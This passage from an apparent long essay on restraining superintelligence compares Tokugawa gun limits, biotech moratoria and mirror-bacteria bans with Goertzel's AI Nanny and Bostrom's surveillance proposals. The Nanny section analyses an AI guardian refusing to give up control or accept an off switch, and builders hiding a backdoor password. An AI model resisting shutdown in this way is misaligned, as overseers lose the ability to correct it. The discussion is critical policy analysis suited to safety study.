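Under these conditions a lord gained very little by cheating, but some did. MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* reports that the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking at Kunitomo, one of the two largest gun works in Japan, and then set up a hidden works that kept producing until the nineteenth century. Villagers cheated too. A survey in the domain of Kishū counted 6,994 licensed guns for hunting and crop protection, and officials confiscated another 8,013.

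The Tokugawa peace survived violations on a scale that would wreck many modern treaties. A few thousand extra matchlocks could not defeat the shogunate and its allies, and a lord who rebelled would have put his family's lives at risk, so the limit could withstand generations of violations. A ban on superintelligence would have much less room for error if a single successful violation were enough to end it.

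Fear of punishment was only part of the explanation. Enomoto describes an informal understanding between lords and peasants that neither would shoot at the other. Peasants sometimes took guns to protests, but they fired them as signals. Lords held back partly because they would have lost their legitimacy by shooting their own villagers. Both sides could keep guns because each expected restraint from the other, and any breach would have been public.

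The political order also came before the limit on guns. In *Guns and Government* (2017), which compares Japan with Europe, the historian Stephen Morillo argues that strong government, more than guns, drove military change in Japan. On this view, gun control did not produce the long peace, and the government could safely let its weapons grow old because it had already won the wars.

The limit on firearms lasted 246 years, counting from the order of 1607 to the arrival of American warships in 1853. With a 1 per cent chance of collapse each year, it would have had only about an 8 per cent chance of lasting that long, so the yearly risk was probably lower. But writers picked out this case because it lasted, and they seldom mention restrictions that failed within a decade. It shows that long restraint is possible, but is weak evidence of how often restraint succeeds.

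### The arrival of an outside rival

Some Japanese officials and scholars saw the danger of Western weapons before 1853. Britain's defeat of China in the Opium War, which ended in 1842, showed how powerful these were, and a Japanese strategist judged Edo's coastal defences poor that year. Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with his squadron in 1853 to open the country to American ships, and the shogunate could not control the United States with taxes, licences or hostages.

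By then the military gap was very wide. Toru Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, recounts a contest that the lord of the Satsuma domain watched in 1865. A matchlock expert and his best pupils shot from 200 yards at a metal target about three feet across. They mostly missed, and their few hits left faint white marks. An eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loading rifle then drove his bullets halfway through the metal.

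The shogunate tried to catch up. In 1855 it planned to make 10,000 guns at an armoury in Edo, and Hoya reports that 8,000 were made in 1861. But it was short of money. It had stayed in power by keeping the lords weak, but now needed them strong enough to help defend the country, so it let them rearm. In 1867 and 1868 the Satsuma domain bought about 6,600 guns from foreign merchants at Nagasaki, and it joined the Chōshū domain in overthrowing the shogunate. Howell (2024), in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, calls the fighting Japan's first large-scale conflict in two centuries.

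Competition with foreign powers had revived military competition within Japan. The new government found thousands of old matchlocks still in storage, fitted them with modern firing mechanisms, and used them against rebellious samurai.

### Which conditions a planet could reproduce

A limit that covered the whole Earth could not end as Japan's did, because no fleet would arrive from outside. If every country had stopped at the matchlock, Japan's old guns would have been good enough.

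The Earth is divided among rival states, which resemble Japan's lords before 1600 more than the lords under the Tokugawa, because each has its own army and none has to obey another. Japan came under a single ruler through decades of war, which the winners fought with guns. A state that tried to unify the world in the same way with AI might need the most powerful AI to win, and would then have broken the limit it meant to enforce. A singleton, one decision-making agency at the top of the world order, would fill the shogun's role. Without one, states would need an agreement under which cheating gained a state as little as it gained a lord under the Tokugawa.

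Restricting AI as the shogunate restricted guns would be hard because AI, unlike guns, keeps most of its value in peacetime. The shogunate could buy off its main gunmakers by paying stipends to a few dozen families, but AI developers have customers in almost every industry. A country that held back would also give up the advantages Vinge described, and a secret violation would be harder to detect than a gun fired at a village protest.

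Public support may be easier to reproduce. Enomoto traces Japan's present gun laws to the Allied occupation after 1945, not to the Tokugawa. The occupiers ordered the Japanese government to disarm the population, and by the end of March 1946 it had collected 395,891 rifles and 897,786 swords. As in 1607, the victors of a war imposed the limit. Yet Japan kept the ban on most private guns after it regained independence in 1952, and the public still widely supports it. Enomoto says that force alone cannot explain this and that historians have yet to find the explanation.

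## Limits on biological research, from Asilomar to mirror life

The shogunate could limit guns because it had already defeated everyone who might object. Biologists in rival countries have limited some of their research without a common ruler, while the rest of their field kept advancing. A limit on AI would have to work under much the same conditions. Scientists or governments have tried to limit genetic engineering, the cloning and gene editing of children, biological weapons, and "mirror" bacteria, which nobody can yet make.

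### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. The bacterium was usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. A strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread among people, and nobody knew how likely that was. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking scientists to put off the most worrying experiments. The letter had no legal force, but by Berg's later account everybody complied.

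The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists from many countries met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to end it. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that they agreed most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. For the safest experiments, researchers only had to wear lab coats, keep food out of the laboratory and follow a few similar rules. The riskiest experiments needed air locks, showers on the way out, and filters or incinerators for the exhaust air.

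The participants also wanted biological barriers, meaning bacteria too delicate to live outside a laboratory and DNA carriers that could not move into other hosts. They expected these to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. Some experiments still had to wait, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

The scientists at Asilomar expected the rules to loosen and called their own risk ratings interim. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their recommendations into guidelines for the laboratories it funded. The NIH began to relax the guidelines within three years, as tests and experience did not reveal the feared hazards, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

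Commercial interest also favoured relaxing the rules. Berg and colleagues had written in 1975 that the techniques had no practical application yet. Investors founded Genentech a year later, its scientists and their partners got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and American regulators approved the drug in 1982. The influence of evidence is hard to separate from that of commerce, since many of the scientists who judged the risks also wanted to do the work. But nobody has traced an epidemic to this research in half a century, so the decision to relax the rules was probably right.

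Asilomar is a good precedent for a pause but not for a permanent ban. It also depended on a technical advantage that AI may lack. Scientists gave up little by using weakened bacteria, which can copy DNA about as well as healthy ones, whereas Vinge expected safety rules to make an AI less capable.

### Cloned and edited children

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned an adult sheep. They had put the nucleus of one of its cells into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed, and needed 277 such eggs to produce one lamb, Dolly. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning, and in January 1998 European states began signing a protocol prohibiting human cloning. Dozens of countries passed their own bans. In 2005 the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration because states disagreed about cloning embryos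 for research. The US Congress never passed a federal ban.

In almost thirty years nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so technical difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. Few people want a clone badly enough to risk a damaged child, and infertile couples have other ways to become parents.

Germline engineering, which McKibben opposed, became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise way of cutting DNA. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to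 enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the girls gained little in return for the risk of unintended genetic changes.

Several American scientists knew of He's plans and did not report them, which counts against Joy's idea that a professional oath would expose forbidden work.

A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. In 2019 a group of scientists that included Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR called for a worldwide moratorium on the practice. A third edited child was born from He's project, but nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. The limit could survive a violation, as Tokugawa Japan's limits on guns survived villagers hiding some, because three edited children gave no other country a reason to rush into doing the same.

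That may change if the work becomes profitable. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent disease.

### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which Joy wanted to extend to other technologies, took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the convention has no inspectors.

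The Soviet Union was one of the sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it secretly expanded its own weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. They also genetically engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, work that the scientists at Asilomar had wanted to allow only under moderate or high containment.

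In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but could prove little until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975.

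Some people who had worked in the programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. This is close to Vinge's reasoning. Without inspections, neither side could show that it had stopped.

The convention still achieved something. The United States destroyed its stocks, and no state is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale in war since 1945. But the strongest countries gave up little by renouncing these weapons. Germs are slow and unpredictable and can infect the army that releases them, and those countries also had nuclear weapons. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect its companies' secrets. AI companies could object to inspections to protect their own valuable secrets.

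### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life on Earth almost always uses only one form of each. Chemists can build the mirror images of some of these molecules, and a few look promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules and would reproduce.

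WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that immune systems, and the viruses and predators that kill bacteria, evolved to recognise the natural forms. A mirror bacterium might therefore escape these controls, infect people, animals and plants, and spread like an invasive species. Most antibiotics would not work on it. Doctors might develop new treatments for people, but probably not for every other species at risk.

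Thirty-eight scientists published a warning in *Science* on 12 December 2024, together with a 299-page technical report. Two were Nobel laureates and 16 belonged to national academies, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. They asked that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safety features, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. Some had hoped to make one themselves. Adamala and Glass, in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, recall starting work on a mirror cell around 2018. The two describe themselves as passionate defenders of scientific freedom who seldom call for a ban, but they concluded that this work should stop.

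The signatories did not have to give up much. WHO sees few likely benefits from mirror life beyond scientific curiosity. Mirror bacteria could make mirror-image drugs, but chemists could probably make enough without them. WHO also puts the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the signatories believe nobody is now trying to create it. The limit has therefore held since 2024 without anyone being able to break it.

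Funders and governments have begun to turn the warning into rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for such work, according to ECOticias. The American government went further in July 2026 with its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which prohibits federal funding for seven categories of dangerous research on biological agents. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, as the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. Researchers who break the rules can lose access to federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

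This policy has a large gap because it covers only research with federal support, though officials will explore ways to regulate private work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. As of September 2026 no government had outlawed mirror life, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban the research at this stage, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Some also doubt the forecast of catastrophe. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British scientific advisers thought the reversed structure might make a mirror bacterium harder for the immune system to detect, but also less able to infect ordinary cells.

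The hardest decision is where to stop on the way to a mirror cell. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, including enzymes. Some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the machinery that would assemble mirror proteins. A mirror ribosome could also make useful drugs, so giving it up would mean losing more benefits than giving up a mirror bacterium.

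The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, and said that regulating the enabling technologies would need more discussion. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for global rules and for checks on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, but would still allow useful mirror molecules. Because a single escape could be irreversible, it is important to stop somebody before the last step in making a mirror organism, and checks on orders might do that.

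### How AI compares

These limits had different kinds of support:

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Cloned or edited children | Biological weapons | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little profit lost | Only at first | Yes, so far | Yes | Yes |
| Visible product | No | Yes, a child | No | No, unless it spreads |
| Small expert community | Yes, in 1974 | Less so, as CRISPR is widely available | No | Yes |
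| Moral revulsion | Some | Strong | Strong | More fear than revulsion |
| Safer route to the benefits | Weakened bacteria | Other fertility treatment | Other weapons | Chemical synthesis |
| Result | Scientists resumed in under a year | Three known edited children | Large secret violation | No known attempt |

Technologies are easier to restrain when there is little profit in them, and this is the condition AI is furthest from meeting. A cloned baby would earn its maker very little by comparison. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a study of technologies that people held back from, the research group AI Impacts expected companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or of geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate. It noted that Microsoft had already put $10 billion into OpenAI.

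The comparison is less one-sided on visibility. Neighbours and doctors can notice a child, while a data centre that trains an AI model looks much like one that updates a search engine, as AI Impacts points out. But a large data centre is easier to find than a weapons laboratory disguised as a drug company. Inspectors who knew where the chips were would have a place to start, which the Biological Weapons Convention never provided.

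In 1974 a letter from a few respected scientists could reach nearly everyone able to do the experiments. AI is well past that stage, with a huge body of published research and many people who have built careers on it. A few companies still do most of the most expensive training, so they could stop development of the largest models, but they compete with one another far more directly than Berg's colleagues did.

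Moral revulsion against AI is also weak. Many people who knew no biology found human cloning repugnant, while people know AI mainly as a helpful product. AI Impacts thinks the world would be much safer if people thought building AI in defiance of regulations was about as villainous as building an unauthorised nuclear reactor. Public attitudes can harden after an accident. Opponents of nuclear power and of medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers still cite disasters and scandals from decades ago.

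An AI system that only designs drugs could provide some of the benefits people hope for from superintelligence more safely, much as chemical synthesis could replace mirror bacteria. But it would be a less complete substitute, because superintelligence would have thousands of uses, while mirror bacteria have one main use.

AI also differs from most of these technologies in its narrow margin for error. AI Impacts observes that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear plants were about twice as dangerous as one. Mirror bacteria leave as little margin for error as AI, but nobody yet knows whether a limit on them would hold if someone seriously tried to make them.

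### Whether people resist temptation or just avoid bad bargains

The more hopeful reading of this record is that people often decline tempting technologies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who helped to found AI Impacts, argued that such restraint is ordinary. She listed valuable technologies that people had slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including genetically modified food, nuclear energy and human cloning. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also noted that many countries had barely pursued human genetic modification, even without any explicit agreement, although it might have made them more competitive.

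Grace also thought that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans were dying of bacterial illness each year then. If such a valuable discovery went undeveloped for eleven years with nobody opposing it, deliberate opposition might delay other technologies for much longer. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas made a similar case in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), which describes many strategically promising technologies that people delayed or never built, though contemporaries had thought them inevitable.

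AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test, looking for cases in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied nuclear power, geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and found enormous sums at stake. Geoengineering, for example, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of that amount, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most experiments.

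Heninger's cases suggest that a few scientists can hold back a whole field while it is young, and that they can also end that restraint. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years. Regulation can last longer because officials take the blame when something they approve goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well, so they tend to refuse approval.

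Less hopefully, these limits may have held because nobody able to break them had much to gain. AI Impacts accepts that this is the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. For example, a cooler climate would benefit the whole world, but no company could charge for it, and drug companies would have sold about as many covid vaccines if they had finished a month earlier. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering and biological weapons only as plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

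The biological cases fit the less hopeful reading better. People gave up clones and mirror bacteria, which few of them wanted, but the Soviet Union kept the biological weapons it thought it needed. Recombinant DNA promised large profits, and the limits on it were lifted within a few years, mostly because the danger turned out to be small. None of the four cases shows what happens when a technology earns a lot of money and its danger remains credible, which is the situation that matters for AI.

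AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent an invention much more easily than it can stop an existing one from spreading, because once something has been invented, the designs and skills exist and the benefits are clear. A commenter replied that AI would be harder to regulate than nuclear power, since a developer can train and release a system within a year and might break even a few years later. Both points apply to AI, because nobody has built superintelligence but companies already profit from the systems that lead towards it.

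Grace's best answer to the less hopeful reading is that a machine likely to destroy its makers is worth nothing to them, so anyone tempted to build it is making a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that humanity can stop a technology and that the obstacle is its failure to understand this particular threat. Mirror life gives them some support, since scientists who had wanted to build a mirror cell examined the danger and changed their minds. But those scientists had no product to sell and no close rival, and an AI company with both would need much stronger evidence to be persuaded.

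## A world under surveillance: the AI Nanny and Bostrom's vulnerable world

Grace, Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people who understood the danger of superintelligence would decide not to build it. Other writers assumed that somebody would try anyway, and asked how to stop them in time. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an AI Nanny, a machine that would guard the world for a fixed term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a system in which states watch everyone all the time. Either could in principle hold a civilisation in an intermediate state, but whoever controlled it would have more power than any government has ever had.

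### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, shared many of Joy's and Kurzweil's fears but thought that neither man could enforce his remedy. Regulators were too slow for Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment. If the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. Goertzel also thought nobody knew how to build a superintelligence that would reliably stay friendly. He therefore suggested building a more limited AI first, to keep dangerous technology under control while people worked on that problem. It would have:

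- general intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes
- connections to powerful surveillance systems all over the world, both online and physical
- control of a huge number of robots, and links to robot factories, self-driving cars and automated buildings
- explicit goals, and a design that makes it choose the actions it calculates will best achieve them
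- strong inhibitions against changing those goals, against raising its own intelligence quickly, and against doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand
- instructions to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job
- an instruction to listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals
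- an instruction to hand over the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

Goertzel picked 200 years only for convenience. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) he also allowed for a Nanny that would hold off the singularity for ever.

His argument has five premises. People cannot in practice halt technology. As it advances, smaller and less skilled groups can do more damage. People will become less able to monitor what everyone else is developing. A Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that could be trusted to produce a good singularity. A permanent or very long limit on new technologies is undesirable, which is why he wanted the Nanny to step down. He found the idea of a Nanny odious but compared it to government, which he also disliked and thought necessary.

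The AI described in the first item on the list, as far above people as people are above apes, would already be a superintelligence by the usual definition, so a civilisation that built one would have passed the point where it meant to stop. A Nanny closer to the human level would avoid this problem, but it would be a worse guard. When critics asked how the Nanny would recognise a project to build something smarter than itself, Goertzel told them to imagine a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps, an answer that works only if the Nanny is far more intelligent than the people it supervises.

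### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing a black ball so far through luck rather than care.

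Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If a government had closed physics departments, many clever students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Sooner or later, people would have started using the bombs to destroy cities.

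The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless people leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

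- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing illegal things.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are involved.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely selfish, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

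| Type | Source of the danger | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hidden risk that even careful, cooperating people miss | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution, to a limited extent |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | Policing in every state |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by doing something devastating | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first | Global governance |
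| 2b | Very many people gain from small harms that add up | Much more severe global warming | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |

Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in type 2a because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to someone who takes greater risks. That classification fits as long as training requires huge data centres. If algorithmic progress reduced the necessary compute to an amount a small group could obtain, superintelligence would become a type 1 danger, and an agreement between states would no longer be enough.

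Bostrom sees little hope in stopping technology altogether, and thinks that doing so would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development.

Bostrom also doubts that improving people's motives would help much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many people from that group it would take to devastate civilisation with a given technology. Suppose the number could lie anywhere across three powers of ten, each equally likely. Halving the residual lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of one power, which is a tenth of the range and gives the 10 per cent figure. A range of six powers of ten gives 5 per cent.

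### The freedom tag

Bostrom's remedy for type 1 is preventive policing reliable enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates this with the "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device that everyone would wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would point in all directions and constantly upload encrypted video and sound. AI software would classify what the wearer was doing and send the feed to a monitoring station if something looked suspicious. An officer there could question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a police unit or a drone. People could take the tag off only in places that had enough sensors of their own.

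Bostrom's safeguards include software that blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. People and AI systems also watch the officers for abuse. In another version, 100 randomly chosen citizens see each suspicious feed without knowing whose it is, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of the citizens think it needs investigation.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to Bostrom's surveillance system. He writes that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the total would have been roughly $1.1 trillion, which was slightly more than 1 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates but less than 1 per cent after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. He thinks the system could even save money by nearly eliminating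 many kinds of crime.

Reliability is a harder problem. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If 8,000 people each made one attempt and the police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, eight would succeed. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but not eight plagues that each killed billions. Constant surveillance could also enlarge this group by driving some people to violence. To prevent superintelligence, the police would also have to look for the many ordinary people who would build it for money or fame, expecting it to be safe.

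A forbidden program is also harder to spot on camera than a bomb. The tags could film everything people type, so encryption would not hide much, but software or an officer would still have to tell dangerous AI research from ordinary programming, when there is no clear line even between narrow and general AI.

States would have to build such a system before they needed it, because it would take many years to set up. If a blogger explained how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, the police might have only hours or days to respond. Bostrom suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to use it.

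### Why a singleton would end the race

Policing citizens does not stop a government that wants superintelligence. Bostrom thinks stronger control at home could make conflict between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. He therefore adds a second remedy, global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when they have powerful reasons not to.

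The most complete version is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows because everyone else rewards them for it. It need not manage daily life, and could leave people free to pursue very different goals.

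A singleton is a more direct answer to Vinge's argument than a treaty, because it would have no independent rivals to take up an advance it declined. It would have nothing to gain from a race, and a selfish reason to stop anyone else from building a superintelligence, which would threaten its supremacy. Unlike the shogunate, it would face no outside power unless independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach.

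Competition inside the singleton would be harder to remove. A general or minister who wanted to take over might see building a superintelligence in secret as the best chance of doing so. A world government that could not prevent this would not be a singleton under Bostrom's definition, but the definition does not explain how to build a government that could.

It is also unclear how the world would establish such a system. Bostrom thinks Earth will probably form a singleton eventually, partly because people have moved from small bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. A catastrophe might speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But during the Cold War, countries spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear weapons and achieved only limited disarmament, even though both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them. The difficulty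 of getting countries to cooperate also applies to Goertzel's Nanny. He thought it could be installed only if one party took power without others' consent or governments cooperated much more closely than they did in 2011.

### Whether the guard would stay safe

The Nanny is supposed to give people time to learn how to make a safe superintelligence, but its builders would already need much of that knowledge. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly AI.

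Goertzel thought this was clearly wrong about at least one problem. A friendly superintelligence has to keep its goals while it repeatedly redesigns itself, whereas the Nanny hardly changes itself. That is fair, but the Nanny's builders would still have to give it the right goals. To avoid actions that most people would oppose, for example, it would need to predict human judgements correctly and also care about them. Goertzel admitted that nobody could specify the Nanny's goals precisely, and that it might misinterpret even the instruction to listen when people tell it it has misinterpreted something.

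He was also confident because he expected programmers to write explicit goals into advanced systems. He acknowledged that a Nanny might be harder to make from a system its designers barely understood. Today's leading models are closer to that kind of system, because developers shape their behaviour through training and cannot simply read or edit a list of goals inside them.

Critics also asked why the Nanny would not become a dictator. Goertzel replied that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to replace them. But a machine could keep its original goals and still refuse to give up control, because the Nanny has to prevent technologies that would interfere with its work, and an off switch is one of them.

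The AI Nanny's builders might be a greater danger at first, since they could secretly program it to obey them. Goertzel thought fear would discourage this, because anyone who suspected a secret password might capture and torture the developers to get it. But that fear would give the developers at least as much reason to hide the password well. He also suggested an open, international and democratic project, which would be safer but slower. A country that expected a rival to finish first would have a strong reason to build its own Nanny, which would restart the race.

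The term limit is weak because nobody could enforce it against the Nanny. If people discovered a fatal flaw shortly after switching it on, they would have no way to undo the mistake. Goertzel's whole reply to this objection was "Oops." If people solved the problem of friendly AI after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. If they had not solved it after 200, he suggested launching the Nanny again, perhaps with a better condition for handing over. Repeated renewals would turn the pause into a permanent ban. Small annual risks would also add up over the term. If the chance that the Nanny went wrong were 0.1 per cent a year, its chance of lasting 200 years safely would be 82 per cent, but at 1 per cent a year it would be only 13 per cent.

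### The danger of permanent totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, considered whether a totalitarian government could rule the world for a very long time. He noted on Econlib (2005), while preparing the chapter, that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were fairly short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to let people live relatively normal lives after Mao's death.

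Caplan wanted to know whether this was luck. He thought totalitarian rulers had trouble finding successors who would carry on the system. They could shield future leaders from foreign ideas, but then the country would fall dangerously behind its freer rivals. If they let those ideas in, the next generation might lose faith in the system. He concluded that the greatest dangers were political movement towards world government and technologies that solve the succession problem. One such technology would be genetic testing, which a regime could use to keep people prone to critical thinking out of the ruling party, as he explains in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom* on Bet On It.

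On this account, an oppressive AI Nanny would be almost ideally suited to last. It would not die, so it would need no successor, and it would have no rivals to keep up with. A singleton run by people would still have to manage succession, but without the foreign competition that makes succession so hard.

Bostrom takes this danger seriously too. A badly governed state today may lose people to its neighbours, fall behind them or learn from their example, but a world with a single bad government would have none of these checks. He also worries that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and that people who felt permanently watched would become cautious and conventional. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* likewise argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet".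 A reader of Caplan's 2005 post replied that a world government would at least have no foreign enemy, which despots often use to justify extraordinary powers. That might help a little, but a government could easily use the threat of forbidden AI in the same way.

Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000, according to Econlib (2008). He also told readers not to lose sleep over it. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, describes the route to such a regime as a series of unlikely steps. The regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. But people who set up worldwide surveillance under a single authority would take the first step deliberately and make the second much easier. Caplan's 5 per cent covers all possible futures, so the chance in a world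 with such surveillance would be considerably higher.

Whether surveillance is worth this risk depends largely on how likely catastrophe is without it. Suppose surveillance would cut the chance of catastrophe by three-quarters but bring a 10 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Surveillance would then be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe without it were above about 13 per cent. Caplan thinks people tend to overestimate that chance, since few past problems turned out to be as intolerable as they had seemed. He fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could become the excuse for a world government.

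Bostrom makes no overall judgement. He points out that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. He also suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and officials see only the information they need. This would make abuse harder as long as the parties stayed independent. Bostrom quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined every home fitted with cameras that the police could switch on only with a warrant. The police might respect the rule for many years, but the cameras would still be there when somebody less scrupulous took over.

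### Doubts about the urn, and milder protection

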